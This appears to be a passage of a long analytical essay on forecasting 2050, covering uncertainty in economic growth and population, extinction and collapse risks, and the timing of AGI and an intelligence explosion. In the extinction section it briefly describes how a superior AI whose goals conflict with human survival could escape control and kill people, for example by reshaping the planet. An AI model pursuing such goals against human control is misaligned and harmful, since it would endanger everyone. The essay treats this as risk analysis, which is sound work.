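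A longer horizon leaves more time for a trend to break. If the chance of a break is 3 percent each year, it is about 14 percent within five years and about 50 percent within 23. The effect of a break also has more time to grow. Suppose annual growth drops from 3 percent to 1 percent after five years. A forecast that assumed 3 percent throughout will be 4 percent too high in year seven and 42 percent too high in year 23.

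The world economy as a whole has also broken from its past trends. Bostrom pointed out that its doubling time has shortened drastically several times, including with the spread of farming and the Industrial Revolution. Nobody extrapolating from the economy of 1700 would have predicted the growth of the next three centuries. There have been too few of these transitions for a base rate to help much in judging whether another will come before 2050.

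Great inventions do not always change the rate of economic growth. Liu and McKibbin (2025), in *Long-Term Projections of the World Economy*, note that income per person in the United States has grown at around 2 percent a year for the past 150 years, a period that includes electrification and the computer. One explanation they mention is that a new technology with very wide uses arrives every few decades. If that is right, these breakthroughs sustained the steady growth, and growth could slow or speed up if the next ones were much smaller or larger.

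Standard projections of income per person assume no major technological breakthroughs, no great social or political change and no innovative new policies, according to Liu and McKibbin's survey of the past decade's projections. They think such shocks are likely, but that their nature is too uncertain to justify including them. They also say that confidence intervals over long periods become too wide to be informative, so economists tend to use scenarios instead.

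A projection that excludes some possible events is useful for comparing policies. A finance ministry estimating the savings from a later retirement age needs a common starting point, and it doesn't matter much if that starting point is somewhat wrong. But the projection is a poor guide to what 2050 will be like, because the economists who make it expect some of the excluded events to happen.

### Discoveries that nobody can describe yet

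The philosopher Karl Popper thought one source of uncertainty was impossible to remove, even in principle. His target in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) was the belief that social science can find laws of historical development and use them to foretell the future, as some Marxists claimed to do. In the preface he set out a refutation in five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of human history.
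2. Nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of human history.
4. So there can be no historical social science that corresponds to theoretical physics and could serve as a basis for predicting history.
5. The basic aim of historicism is therefore mistaken, and the doctrine collapses.

The argument depends on step 2. Popper argued that if knowledge really grows, people cannot know today what they will only know tomorrow. Anyone who could use scientific methods to work out next year's discovery would already have made it. He believed this applied to any scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, and to a whole society of them.

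In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Five years later chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus, and in 1945 the United States destroyed two cities with atomic bombs. Someone in 1933 forecasting the wars of the 1940s could not have worked out how such a bomb would function without making some of the discoveries themselves.

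Yet H. G. Wells had described atomic bombs in a novel published in 1914. He got most of the physics wrong, but he saw that people might one day release the energy in atoms and would probably use it in war. Step 2 is therefore convincing about the content of a discovery but much less so about what it will eventually allow people to do. Forecasters can also sometimes predict the pace of progress without knowing the details. For decades, chip makers planned around a steady rise in the number of components per chip before anyone knew how engineers would achieve each increase.

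Popper wrote that his argument was compatible with testing a theory, for example in economics, by predicting what will happen under given conditions. The argument rules out predictions of history only to the extent that new knowledge affects the outcome, so someone can still predict roughly how many of today's adults will be alive in 2050. Someone can also think a certain technology has a 30% chance of existing by then, because the argument is only about what science can establish.

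Bostrom was much more optimistic than Popper about predicting the very long run. Under his "technological completion conjecture", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless research effectively stops. He compared this to pouring sand into a box. Where the sand is poured determines which parts fill first, but the whole box eventually fills. If the conjecture is true, someone who can show that a technology is physically possible has learned something about the distant future. But 2050 is very early in this process, when the order of discoveries still matters, so the conjecture does little to answer Popper for dates that near.

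### How uncertain economic growth is

*Uncertainty in forecasts of long-run economic growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) compares two estimates of the combined effect of uncertain growth rates, lasting shocks and past changes in trend, one from an expert survey and the other from a statistical method.

| | Expert survey | Statistical method |
|---|---|---|
| Based on | Economists' judgement | The record of past growth |
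| Where the range comes from | Growth rates that each expert considers low, middling or high for each region | How far average growth has drifted over long periods |
| Room for unprecedented events | Only if the experts think of them | Only if the effects resemble past swings |

The survey asked experts for percentiles. An expert sees a 10 percent chance that the true growth rate will fall below her 10th percentile and a 10 percent chance that it will exceed her 90th. The statistical method ignores booms and recessions and focuses on slow movements in growth. Müller and Watson (2016), in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Prediction*, developed such a method for average growth over 10 to 75 years. It allows for the possibility that the underlying growth rate drifts.

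Both methods gave much wider ranges than studies of climate change were using at the time. Christensen and colleagues' main estimate is that world output per person will grow by 2.1 percent a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. An early presentation of the survey results, Christensen's *Expert Survey on Long-Run Economic Growth* (2015), had a similar mean of 2.29 percent and standard deviation of 1.15 percentage points.

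If the probabilities follow a bell curve, there is about a two-thirds chance that annual growth will average between 1.0 and 3.2 percent. That range would make people in 2100 between 2.4 and 17 times as rich as in 2010. If the same range applied from 2010 to 2050, people would be between 1.5 and 3.5 times as rich by the end of that period.

These figures also allow a rough check on Bostrom's factor of seven, which was for the whole economy. He expected population to rise from 6.6 billion to just over 9 billion, so income per person would have grown about fivefold, or 3.9 percent a year. That rate is about 1.6 standard deviations above the central estimate of Christensen and colleagues, and on a bell curve the chance of exceeding it is about one in twenty. The comparison is approximate because the periods differ, but it suggests that simply continuing a past trend can produce a fairly extreme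 forecast.

Uncertainty about economic growth also makes other projections less certain. Richer people have generally used more energy, so the same research implied a more than 35 percent chance that greenhouse gas concentrations would exceed those in the most severe scenario then available, according to the university press release *Uncertainty in long-run economic growth likely points toward greater emissions* (2018). Cheaper solar power and new climate policies have since weakened the link between growth and emissions, so long-range estimates can also go wrong because the relationships they assume change.

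The experts surveyed knew the same history that went into the statistical model, so the survey and the model could easily share a mistake. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be.

Müller, Stock and Watson (2022) used a more elaborate model in *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting* to project incomes in many countries together. According to their 2019 working paper, they took up to 118 years of data for countries with 97 percent of the world's population and filtered out movements shorter than about 15 years. They split each country's income into a global part, which rises for everyone, and a national part, which may drift back towards the global path over centuries.

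In the working paper, Müller and colleagues projected that world income per person would grow by 2.0 percent a year over the next century, with a 67 percent interval of 1.1 to 3.0 percent. After a hundred years, people would be three times as rich at the low end of that interval and 19 times as rich at the high end. For the United States over 50 years, the interval is 0.6 to 2.7 percent a year, so the average American could end up anywhere from a third richer to almost four times as rich. Liberia's history has been so turbulent that the 90 percent interval for its income in 50 years includes levels below those of the 1960s.

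Their intervals for average growth are narrower over 100 years (2.2 percentage points on average) than over 50 (2.7), because good and bad decades partly cancel out in a longer average. The level of income still becomes more uncertain, since the error in the growth rate, though smaller, compounds for twice as long.

A century of data was also too little to determine how much the global growth rate itself drifts. The economists' estimate of this drift hardly moved from their initial assumption. Assuming more drift widened the forecast range, so the width of the range depends partly on judgement.

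Neither study adequately accounts for human extinction or superintelligence. Müller and colleagues assume that the process behind the past century's growth is a useful guide to the next. That century included two world wars and the Great Depression, but not extinction or machines that could do all human work. The model also cannot produce extinction as an outcome, because income per person is undefined when there are no people. It does occasionally generate extremely fast growth, but only by chance. Economists who later used its projections removed some of the extremes. According to the *BPEA Appendix*, a technical supplement to their work on the cost of carbon emissions, these included cases where growth averaged less than −1 percent or more than 5 percent a year until 2300, which no country has sustained for so long.

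The experts in Christensen's survey were free to consider outcomes such as extinction or explosive growth, but their answers would not necessarily show it. Someone who believed there was a 5 percent chance of each could leave both out of her forecast and barely change her 10th and 90th percentiles. To learn what economists think about advanced AI, researchers have to ask them about it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* did this with 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026.

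### Why population is easier to predict

World population in 2050 is far less uncertain than income. The United Nations' 2024 population projections have a central figure of about 9.7 billion people, up from 8.2 billion in 2024. The 2022 projections had nearly the same central figure, with a 95 percent interval of 9.4 to 10.0 billion, or only about 3 percent either way.

The central figure has moved around more than the interval might suggest.

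| Year of UN revision | Projected world population in 2050 |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 10.0 billion |
| 1994 | 9.8 billion |
| 1998 | 8.9 billion |
| 2002 | 8.9 billion |
| 2004 | 9.1 billion |
| 2010 | 9.3 billion |
| 2017 | 9.8 billion |
| 2024 | 9.7 billion |

Demographers lowered the projection in the 1990s as birth rates fell faster than expected and AIDS spread in Africa. They raised it again when African birth rates fell more slowly than expected. The 1998 and 2002 projections are well below the interval published in 2022. Some extra error is expected because they were made about 50 years ahead rather than 28, but they are still a reason to treat the interval as slightly too narrow.

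The UN's projections of world population have an excellent record by the standards of long-range forecasting. In the late 1950s it projected about 6.3 billion people in 2000, and the actual number was about 6.1 billion. Errors for single countries are often much larger, but they partly cancel out in the world total. For example, the UN's 2019 revision projected that South Korean women would average about 1.1 children each in the early 2020s, but by 2023 the rate had fallen to 0.72.

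World population is predictable mainly because most of the people who will be alive in 2050 have already been born. Demographers start with the number of people of each age, then move everyone forward a year at a time, subtracting deaths and adding births. People who will be 24 or older in 2050 will all have been born by the end of 2026, and they make up about two-thirds of the projected total. Death rates at most ages change slowly. Births are the main unknown, but most of the women who will have children before 2050 are already alive.

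Errors in population forecasts for 2050 can grow only a little. About 130 million babies are born each year, or 3 billion over 23 years. If demographers overestimate births by 10 percent throughout, their total for 2050 will be about 300 million, or 3 percent, too high. Ordinary shocks change the total even less. The World Health Organization estimated that the covid-19 pandemic caused about 15 million extra deaths in 2020 and 2021, or 0.2 percent of the world's population.

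The UN's interval is based on how birth and death rates have varied in the past, so an unprecedented event could push the population outside it. A disaster would have to kill roughly 300 million people to bring the total from 9.7 billion down to 9.4 billion. That is about four times the death toll of the Second World War, but a large nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might kill that many. Even without a disaster, births could fall further than demographers expect, as they have in South Korea. The UN's figures imply something like 80 million deaths a year in the 2040s, so a treatment for ageing that halved deaths from 2040 onwards would add about 400 million people by 2050, taking the total above the interval.

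## Human extinction or collapse before 2050

Demographers' central figure of about 9.7 billion people in 2050 assumes that no disaster kills a large part of humanity first. Whether that assumption is safe depends on how likely such a disaster is each year and how many years remain. The hazard rate of an event is the probability that it happens in a given year, if it has not happened before. If the hazard rate is the same number h every year, the probability that the event happens within n years is

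P = 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

With a yearly risk of h, the chance of getting through n years safely is (1 − h)ⁿ, so P = 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ. When h is tiny, P is almost exactly n times h. A yearly risk of one in a million therefore comes to about 24 in a million over the 24 years from the start of 2027 to the end of 2050.

A believable value for h is hard to find because human extinction has never happened, and good evidence about its hazard rate exists only for natural causes.

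### Natural causes

*Homo sapiens* has survived at least 200,000 years of asteroids, volcanic eruptions and disease. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses that fact alone to put an upper limit on the natural risk of extinction. It calculates how likely such a long survival would be at different extinction rates. It does not add up the known hazards, because any list might leave out one that nobody has thought of.

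If the yearly extinction rate is a constant μ, the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−μt), and the chance of dying out by then is 1 − e^(−μt). This is the continuous version of the formula above. At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, a species would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance is about one in ten, so the true rate is probably lower than that too. Over 24 years, these two limits on the rate give extinction chances of about 0.17 percent and 0.03 percent.

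Both figures are upper bounds, and the real risk could be far lower. The "one in ten" is the chance that a species facing exactly that rate would last as long as humans have, not the chance that the true rate is higher.

A longer record lowers the ceiling.

| Start of the record | Years survived | Yearly risk almost certainly below | Yearly risk probably below | Probable limit over 24 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
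| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 0.03% |
| Older fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 0.02% |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 0.003% |

The last row needs some care, because several human species died out during those 2 million years while the genus survived.

A more basic objection is that only survivors can look back on a safe record. If a species needs a very long time to develop science, every species that studies its own past will find that it survived for a very long time, however dangerous its world was, so humans may simply have been lucky.

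Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with several models of how long a species takes to become able to study its own history. In the simplest model, a species has the same chance of gaining that ability each year. If the extinction rate were very high, the few species that gained it would mostly have done so unusually fast. Suppose extinction typically comes after 1,000 years, while the ability takes a million years on average to develop. The species that do develop it will typically have taken only about 1,000 years, so they will have a short history to look back on. Humans have a long one, which is still evidence against a high rate. Even in the worst case for this model, the limits over 24 years rise only to about 0.20 and 0.05 percent.

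The objection works if science almost never develops in less than about 200,000 years. Humans would then have to survive that long before anyone could ask about the risk of extinction, so their survival would not be evidence about the risk. The researchers find this implausible because the timing of human development has varied so much. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. This is a reasonable answer, although early art is very different from the science needed to date fossils.

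Other evidence doesn't depend on human survival. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite fossil-based estimates of extinction rates for mammals, the highest of which gives a typical species about a 1 in 560,000 chance of going extinct each year. Mass extinctions have happened about once every 30 million years, and asteroids at least five kilometres wide hit the Earth about once every 6 million years. By one estimate, very large volcanic eruptions happen every 17,000 years on average, but most would probably not threaten the whole human species. People in southern Africa seem to have thrived before and after the most severe eruption of the past 2 million years, that of Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago.

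### Dangers without a long record

The limits apply only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen over human history. Nuclear weapons have existed only since 1945. By the same one-in-ten standard, 81 years of survival rules out only a yearly extinction risk above about 2.8 percent. A risk of 2.8 percent a year would add up to nearly 50 percent by the end of 2050. Hardly anyone thinks nuclear weapons are that likely to cause human extinction, but the record is too short to support that belief, so it has to rest on arguments about what a nuclear war would do.

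Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 were between one in three and even. If just one nuclear war in a thousand would end in human extinction, the extinction risk that year was more than four times their most cautious upper limit on the natural risk.

Modern conditions can also make old dangers worse. Air travel could spread a disease that would once have stayed local, and a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a research review, cites Seth Baum's warning that the natural limit does not account for how such threats interact with the weak points of modern civilization. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that this can happen, and add that if modern conditions more than double a natural risk, most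 of the resulting risk is human-made.

To cause human extinction, a disaster would have to reach practically everyone, in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children.

Nuclear war would not cause human extinction unless its effects on the climate were extreme. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would enter the upper atmosphere and dim sunlight for years, causing crops to fail and people to starve. In one model that ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe, more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after a war between Russia and the United States. Another research team expects much less soot and milder effects. Even 5 billion deaths would leave about 3 billion people alive. Extinction would require farming, fishing and food stores to fail everywhere for longer than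 any group could survive, or another disaster to kill those who remained.

To cause human extinction, a pathogen would have to infect nearly everyone and kill or sterilise nearly everyone it infected. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1 and 5 percent of the world's population. By one estimate, European diseases killed about 90 percent of the indigenous people of the Americas. Bostrom argued that a disease that killed everyone who caught it could kill 95 percent of humanity without causing extinction, if some groups quarantined themselves in time. At today's population, the surviving 5 percent would be about 400 million people.

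An engineered pathogen might evade quarantine by spreading for a long time before causing symptoms, and so reach most of humanity before anyone noticed. To cause extinction, it would still have to reach the most isolated communities, so ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think extinction is most plausible if one or more pathogens combine with other disasters. Experts differ widely on the probability. In a 2017 paper, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie called the risk of extinction from an engineered pathogen "extremely low" without ruling it out. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, put the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 over the coming century.

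Mirror bacteria could be harder to escape. The molecules of all known organisms have a particular handedness, like a left or right glove, and biologists might one day build bacteria from molecules with the opposite handedness. In 2024 a group of leading scientists called for a halt to research aimed at making them. They argued that such bacteria would probably resist predators and evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. If the bacteria spread through the environment, they could attack survivors and their crops, and the epidemic might never end.

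AI could contribute to a catastrophe by making weapons more powerful or speeding up dangerous biology, but the obstacles just described would still apply. It could lead to extinction most directly if people lost control of a system that plans better than they do. For that to kill everyone, someone would have to build such a system (when this is likely to happen is disputed separately), its goals would have to conflict with human survival, it would need the physical means to pursue them, and people would have to fail to stop it.

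Rose Hadshar, in a summary written with the Forecasting Research Institute, collected the arguments that forecasters made in 2022 about whether AI could cause human extinction. Doubters said that killing everyone would be extremely difficult because millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI system would gain little from the effort. Others replied that it would not need to track anyone down. It might change the whole planet for its own purposes, for example by lowering the temperature, and people would die as a side effect. Unlike soot or a virus, an AI system could also respond to what survivors did.

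### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Those arguments come from a tournament that the institute ran from June to October 2022, finishing a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range political and economic questions. The others were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and related subjects.

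Forecasting tournaments normally reward people whose predictions come true. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) explained that this works poorly for extinction because feedback comes slowly and it is hard to find nearer events that reliably indicate the long-run outcome. For dates after 2030, the organisers therefore also asked participants to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and rewarded those who came closest. They also offered prizes for well-reasoned explanations.

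Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed and revised them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. Next, the organisers merged expert teams with superforecaster teams. In the last stage, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own again.

The questions covered two levels of disaster. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. Extinction included any case in which fewer than 5,000 people remained, so it was slightly broader than the death of everyone. These were the median forecasts for 2050:

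| Cause and group | Catastrophe by 2050 | Extinction by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| AI: superforecasters | 0.73% | 0.03% |
| AI: AI experts | 5% | 1.1% |
| Nuclear war: superforecasters | 1.83% | 0.01% |
| Asteroids and other non-human causes: superforecasters | 0.015% | 0.0014% |
| Any cause: superforecasters | 3.85% | 0.3% |

Superforecasters considered nuclear war more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2050, but AI more likely to kill practically everyone. Dividing their median probability of extinction by their median probability of catastrophe suggests that they expected roughly one in 180 nuclear catastrophes and one in 24 AI catastrophes to lead to extinction. The AI experts' answers imply more than one in five for AI catastrophes.

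The figures for 2100 allow a fuller comparison. The expert figures for each cause come from specialists in that field, and those in the last row come from all the experts.

| Cause | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Experts: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Asteroids and other non-human causes | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Any cause | 1% | 6% |

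In a separate survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave engineered pathogens a 0.01 percent chance of causing extinction by 2100.

Superforecasters and experts agreed about non-human causes, for which there is a long record. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with the institute's research director, Karger said this result counted against the idea that experts exaggerate every small probability. The superforecasters' figure for 2050 is equivalent to about 1 in 2 million a year, well within the natural limit.

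Very low probability estimates for human-made risks are less trustworthy. The superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause by 2050 is about seven times the sum of their medians for AI, nuclear war and non-human causes. Medians need not add up exactly, and pathogens or combined disasters could account for part of the gap. These explanations can't easily account for a factor of seven, though, because superforecasters thought extinction from pathogens very unlikely even by 2100. Karger said researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of such unlikely events.

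Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of debate, despite incentives to share their best arguments. They consider this less puzzling if people mainly looked for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs and faced little risk that events would soon prove them wrong.

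The institute then ran a smaller project with 22 people chosen because they disagreed strongly about AI. The worried group put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at around 25 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.1 percent. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Karger judged that they largely understood each other's arguments by the end, yet their views hardly converged. They also considered which events before 2030 might change their minds, but even the most informative of these would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

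Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in at least 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100. The worried group gave a 40 percent chance of extinction or certain other very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30 percent. So someone can think AI is very dangerous in the long run and still consider it a minor threat before 2050.

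By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's shorter-range questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on them. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk, so it gives little reason to favour either the higher or the lower risk estimates.

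Both groups had underestimated how fast AI would progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent.

The superforecasters' figures for AI extinction are therefore probably lower than their own reasoning would now support. In a survey after the tournament, they raised their median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.225 percent to only 1 percent on the assumption that AI able to replace human labour cheaply, or to transform the economy as profoundly, arrived by 2070. Faster progress makes that assumption more likely, but it does not show that the experts were right about the danger, because predicting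 what AI can do is different from predicting whether people will keep control of it.

### Toby Ord's one in six

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six. If the annual risk were constant, it would be about 0.18 percent, and the risk over the 24 years to the end of 2050 would be about 4 percent (1 − (5/6)^(24/100)).

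A constant rate is a poor assumption for Ord's total, because most of the risk comes from technology that people were still developing when he made his estimate. It does suit asteroids, which are no more likely to hit the Earth in one decade than in another, but he put the risk from all natural causes at only 0.01 percent. He gave nuclear war 0.1 percent and AI 10 percent, and engineered pandemics and other human-made dangers make up most of the rest. The risk from AI might be close to zero until very capable systems arrive, high for some years afterwards, and low again if people learn to control them.

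For the same estimate of risk over the century, the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2050 depends heavily on when the AI risk falls. If Ord's total is right and all the other risks are spread evenly over the century, the chance is a little under 2 percent when all of the AI risk falls after 2050, and about 12 percent when all of it falls between 2027 and 2050.

The tournament's AI experts and superforecasters also spread the risk differently over time. The experts' estimates of 1.1 percent by 2050 and 3 percent by 2100 fit an almost constant yearly risk of extinction. The superforecasters' estimate for 2050 was less than a tenth of their estimate for 2100, so they placed most of the AI risk in the second half of the century.

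Ord's figure also covers more than extinction. He defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes a permanent collapse or a permanent tyranny, even if billions of people survive. The chance of extinction alone should therefore be smaller than 4 percent on the constant-rate assumption. Ord's numbers are also not directly comparable with the tournament's because of this difference in definition, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap on engineered pathogens, where his figure is more than 300 times the superforecasters'.

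ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that Ord meant his numbers to show the right order of magnitude rather than a precise probability. They think it reasonable to regard the numbers as partly guesswork, and they note David Thorstad's criticism that the estimates for climate change and engineered pandemics are too high. Ord's total is similar to the 19 percent risk of extinction before 2100 given by experts on global catastrophe in a 2008 survey. This similarity is weak support for his estimate, since those experts also relied on subjective judgement about technology that did not yet exist.

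### Are the authors a biased sample?

Bostrom noted in 2007 that the scholars who had written about extinction were strikingly pessimistic. The philosopher John Leslie gave humanity a 30 percent chance of not surviving the next five centuries, partly because of a disputed statistical argument about how long humanity is likely to last. The astronomer Martin Rees put humanity's odds of surviving the twenty-first century at no better than even. Richard Posner, a legal scholar, called the risk significant without giving a number. Bostrom himself had argued that it would be misguided to assign less than a 25 percent chance to an existential disaster ever occurring. He suggested that publication bias might partly explain the pessimism, because people who think the danger is severe are more likely to write books about it.

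People who already fear extinction may be more likely to become experts on it. The tournament provides a rough test of this, because superforecasters earned their reputation on other subjects. Their median probability of extinction by 2100 was a sixth of the experts', as one would expect if the explanation were right. The two groups' agreement on non-human causes also fits, since a worried temperament affects an estimate less when there is a long record of evidence.

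It is also what one would expect if experts know something that superforecasters don't. The experts had been less wrong about AI progress. Superforecasters may also have their own bias toward expecting little change, because they earned their reputation on short-range questions, where that assumption often works well. On the 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change.

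Publication bias is a weaker explanation for the results of a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, who had published on AI rather than on extinction. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent of them put the chance of advanced AI causing human extinction or something equally bad at 10 percent or more. Worried researchers may have been more willing to answer, and many leading researchers consider such outcomes highly unlikely, but concern is clearly not limited to people who write about extinction.

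Bostrom's suspicion is therefore probably right in part. It is a good reason to assign a lower probability than the best-known authors propose, but the evidence does not justify going as low as the superforecasters did.

### Collapse and recovery

A worldwide collapse is probably much more likely than extinction, because a disaster can wreck the systems most people depend on without reaching every community.

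Many societies have collapsed, but their history does not provide a useful base rate for a worldwide collapse. Bostrom describes two well-known attempts to explain past collapses. Joseph Tainter argued that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, with more officials, infrastructure and armies, until the burden of the extra complexity outweighs its benefits. Jared Diamond emphasised environmental damage such as deforestation and exhausted soil. Both studied local societies, whereas a worldwide collapse would need failures almost everywhere at about the same time. Trade makes that less likely by letting regions help each other, but also more likely by making them depend on the same supplies. Rees has warned that cities would quickly become uninhabitable if a disaster interrupted power and food supplies.

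The chance of a sudden collapse should be lower than the chance of what the tournament called a catastrophe, the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. A worldwide breakdown of food, power and medicine would almost certainly kill that many people, but that many could also die without a collapse. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, yet its kingdoms, towns and churches survived. Superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 3.85 percent. Experts put it at 20 percent by 2100, or roughly 7 percent for 2027 to 2050 if the risk is spread evenly. These rough upper limits may not apply to a slow decline over several decades.

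Rees was more pessimistic, giving even odds that "our present civilisation" would survive. Bostrom presents this as a forecast of human survival, but Rees's wording is closer to a forecast about collapse. If the annual risk is constant from 2003, when Rees published the estimate, the risk between 2027 and the end of 2050 is about 16 percent. He offered the estimate as a personal judgement, so it deserves less weight than the median of many forecasters' estimates.

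Climate change adds more to the risk of collapse than to the risk of extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill consider the direct risk of extinction very low, while Luke Kemp and colleagues argue that researchers have neglected the worst cases. Warming could also make other disasters more likely or harder to survive. Similarly, a world recovering from a nuclear war might be unable to contain a pandemic. Treating each danger separately therefore probably understates the risk of collapse.

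Bostrom thought that humanity would very likely recover from a collapse eventually. He found it hard to think of a plausible collapse that would leave survivors but make rebuilding permanently impossible. Survivors would have advantages that the first farmers lacked, such as books, domesticated crops and large amounts of refined metal in the ruins. But earlier generations have already used much of the coal and oil that is easiest to reach. It is uncertain whether an industrial economy could start again without those fuels, and there is no precedent.

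The natural-extinction limits also give some reason for optimism. Humans spent nearly all of their 200,000 years without cities or modern technology, so those limits should apply reasonably well to scattered survivors. If rebuilding took 1,000 years, a yearly risk of extinction of 1 in 87,000 would add up to about 1 percent, and even 1 in 14,000 would add up to about 7 percent. The risk might be higher if very few people survived or if the cause of the collapse persisted, such as an engineered disease that continued to circulate.

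The prospects of recovery determine whether a collapse counts as an existential catastrophe, but they make little difference to a forecast for 2050. If civilization broke down in 2040, people in 2050 would still be living in a collapsed society, even if their descendants were certain to rebuild.

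## Superintelligent machines before 2050

How much of the danger from AI comes before 2050 depends on when very capable systems arrive, and forecasters' estimates differ by decades. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across nearly all mental work, would come first. Superintelligence, which goes well beyond human ability, could follow within months or take another generation, so forecasting 2050 requires estimating both when AGI will arrive and how long after it superintelligence will follow.

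### Good's argument

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good gave a reason to expect a short gap. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

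The word "unquestionably" was too strong, because each improvement uses up an idea and the remaining ideas may be harder to find. If the difficulty of finding them grows faster than the machines' ability, progress slows even though machines do all the work.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turned this into a precise condition. They measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, A, which rises when developers need less computing power to reach a given level of ability. When A doubles, researchers must add twice as much to it each month to keep it growing at the same percentage rate. Growth stays steady if better AI lets them add exactly that much, and speeds up by itself if they can add more.

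Suppose the speed of improvement is proportional to A^ε. The exponent ε, called an elasticity, is the percentage by which the speed rises when A rises by 1 percent.

| Value of ε | Time each doubling takes, compared with the one before | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% longer | Progress slows |
| 1 | The same | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | Progress accelerates |

In the last row, if the first doubling takes a year, all later doublings together take less than seven more years, after which the formula gives infinite efficiency. Real efficiency cannot be infinite, so ε would have to fall at some point. The practical question is how far ability would rise before then.

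ε is the sum of two effects. The first is how past discoveries change the difficulty of new ones. In industries from farming to semiconductors, this effect alone gives a value well below 1, which is why steady progress there has required more and more researchers. The second effect, which is new to AI, is that better systems do some of the research themselves. Cunningham and colleagues call it a self-sustaining acceleration if ε exceeds 1, because progress would then speed up without more people or computing power.

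### How strong the loop is now

To estimate the strength of the loop, Cunningham and colleagues rearranged the condition into three factors whose product must exceed 1:

- The return to research effort is about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.
- The response of AI's ability to efficiency is about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many test results into one score, for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency.
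- The response of research effort to AI's ability is the factor nobody has measured directly.

Dividing 1 by 6.5 gives about 0.15, so each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15 percent more productive.

The researchers roughly compared two models from the AI company Anthropic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, gave engineers no clear speed-up. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic staff surveyed in spring 2026 reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. Reaching the threshold would have required about a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger.

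This conclusion reverses within the range of published inputs, so it can't settle whether an acceleration is near. Estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency run from about threefold to tenfold. At tenfold, the return to research is about 2 and the threshold falls to roughly 7 percent per point, below the estimated 9. Other corrections would raise the threshold. The fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding AI rose 100-fold in six months.

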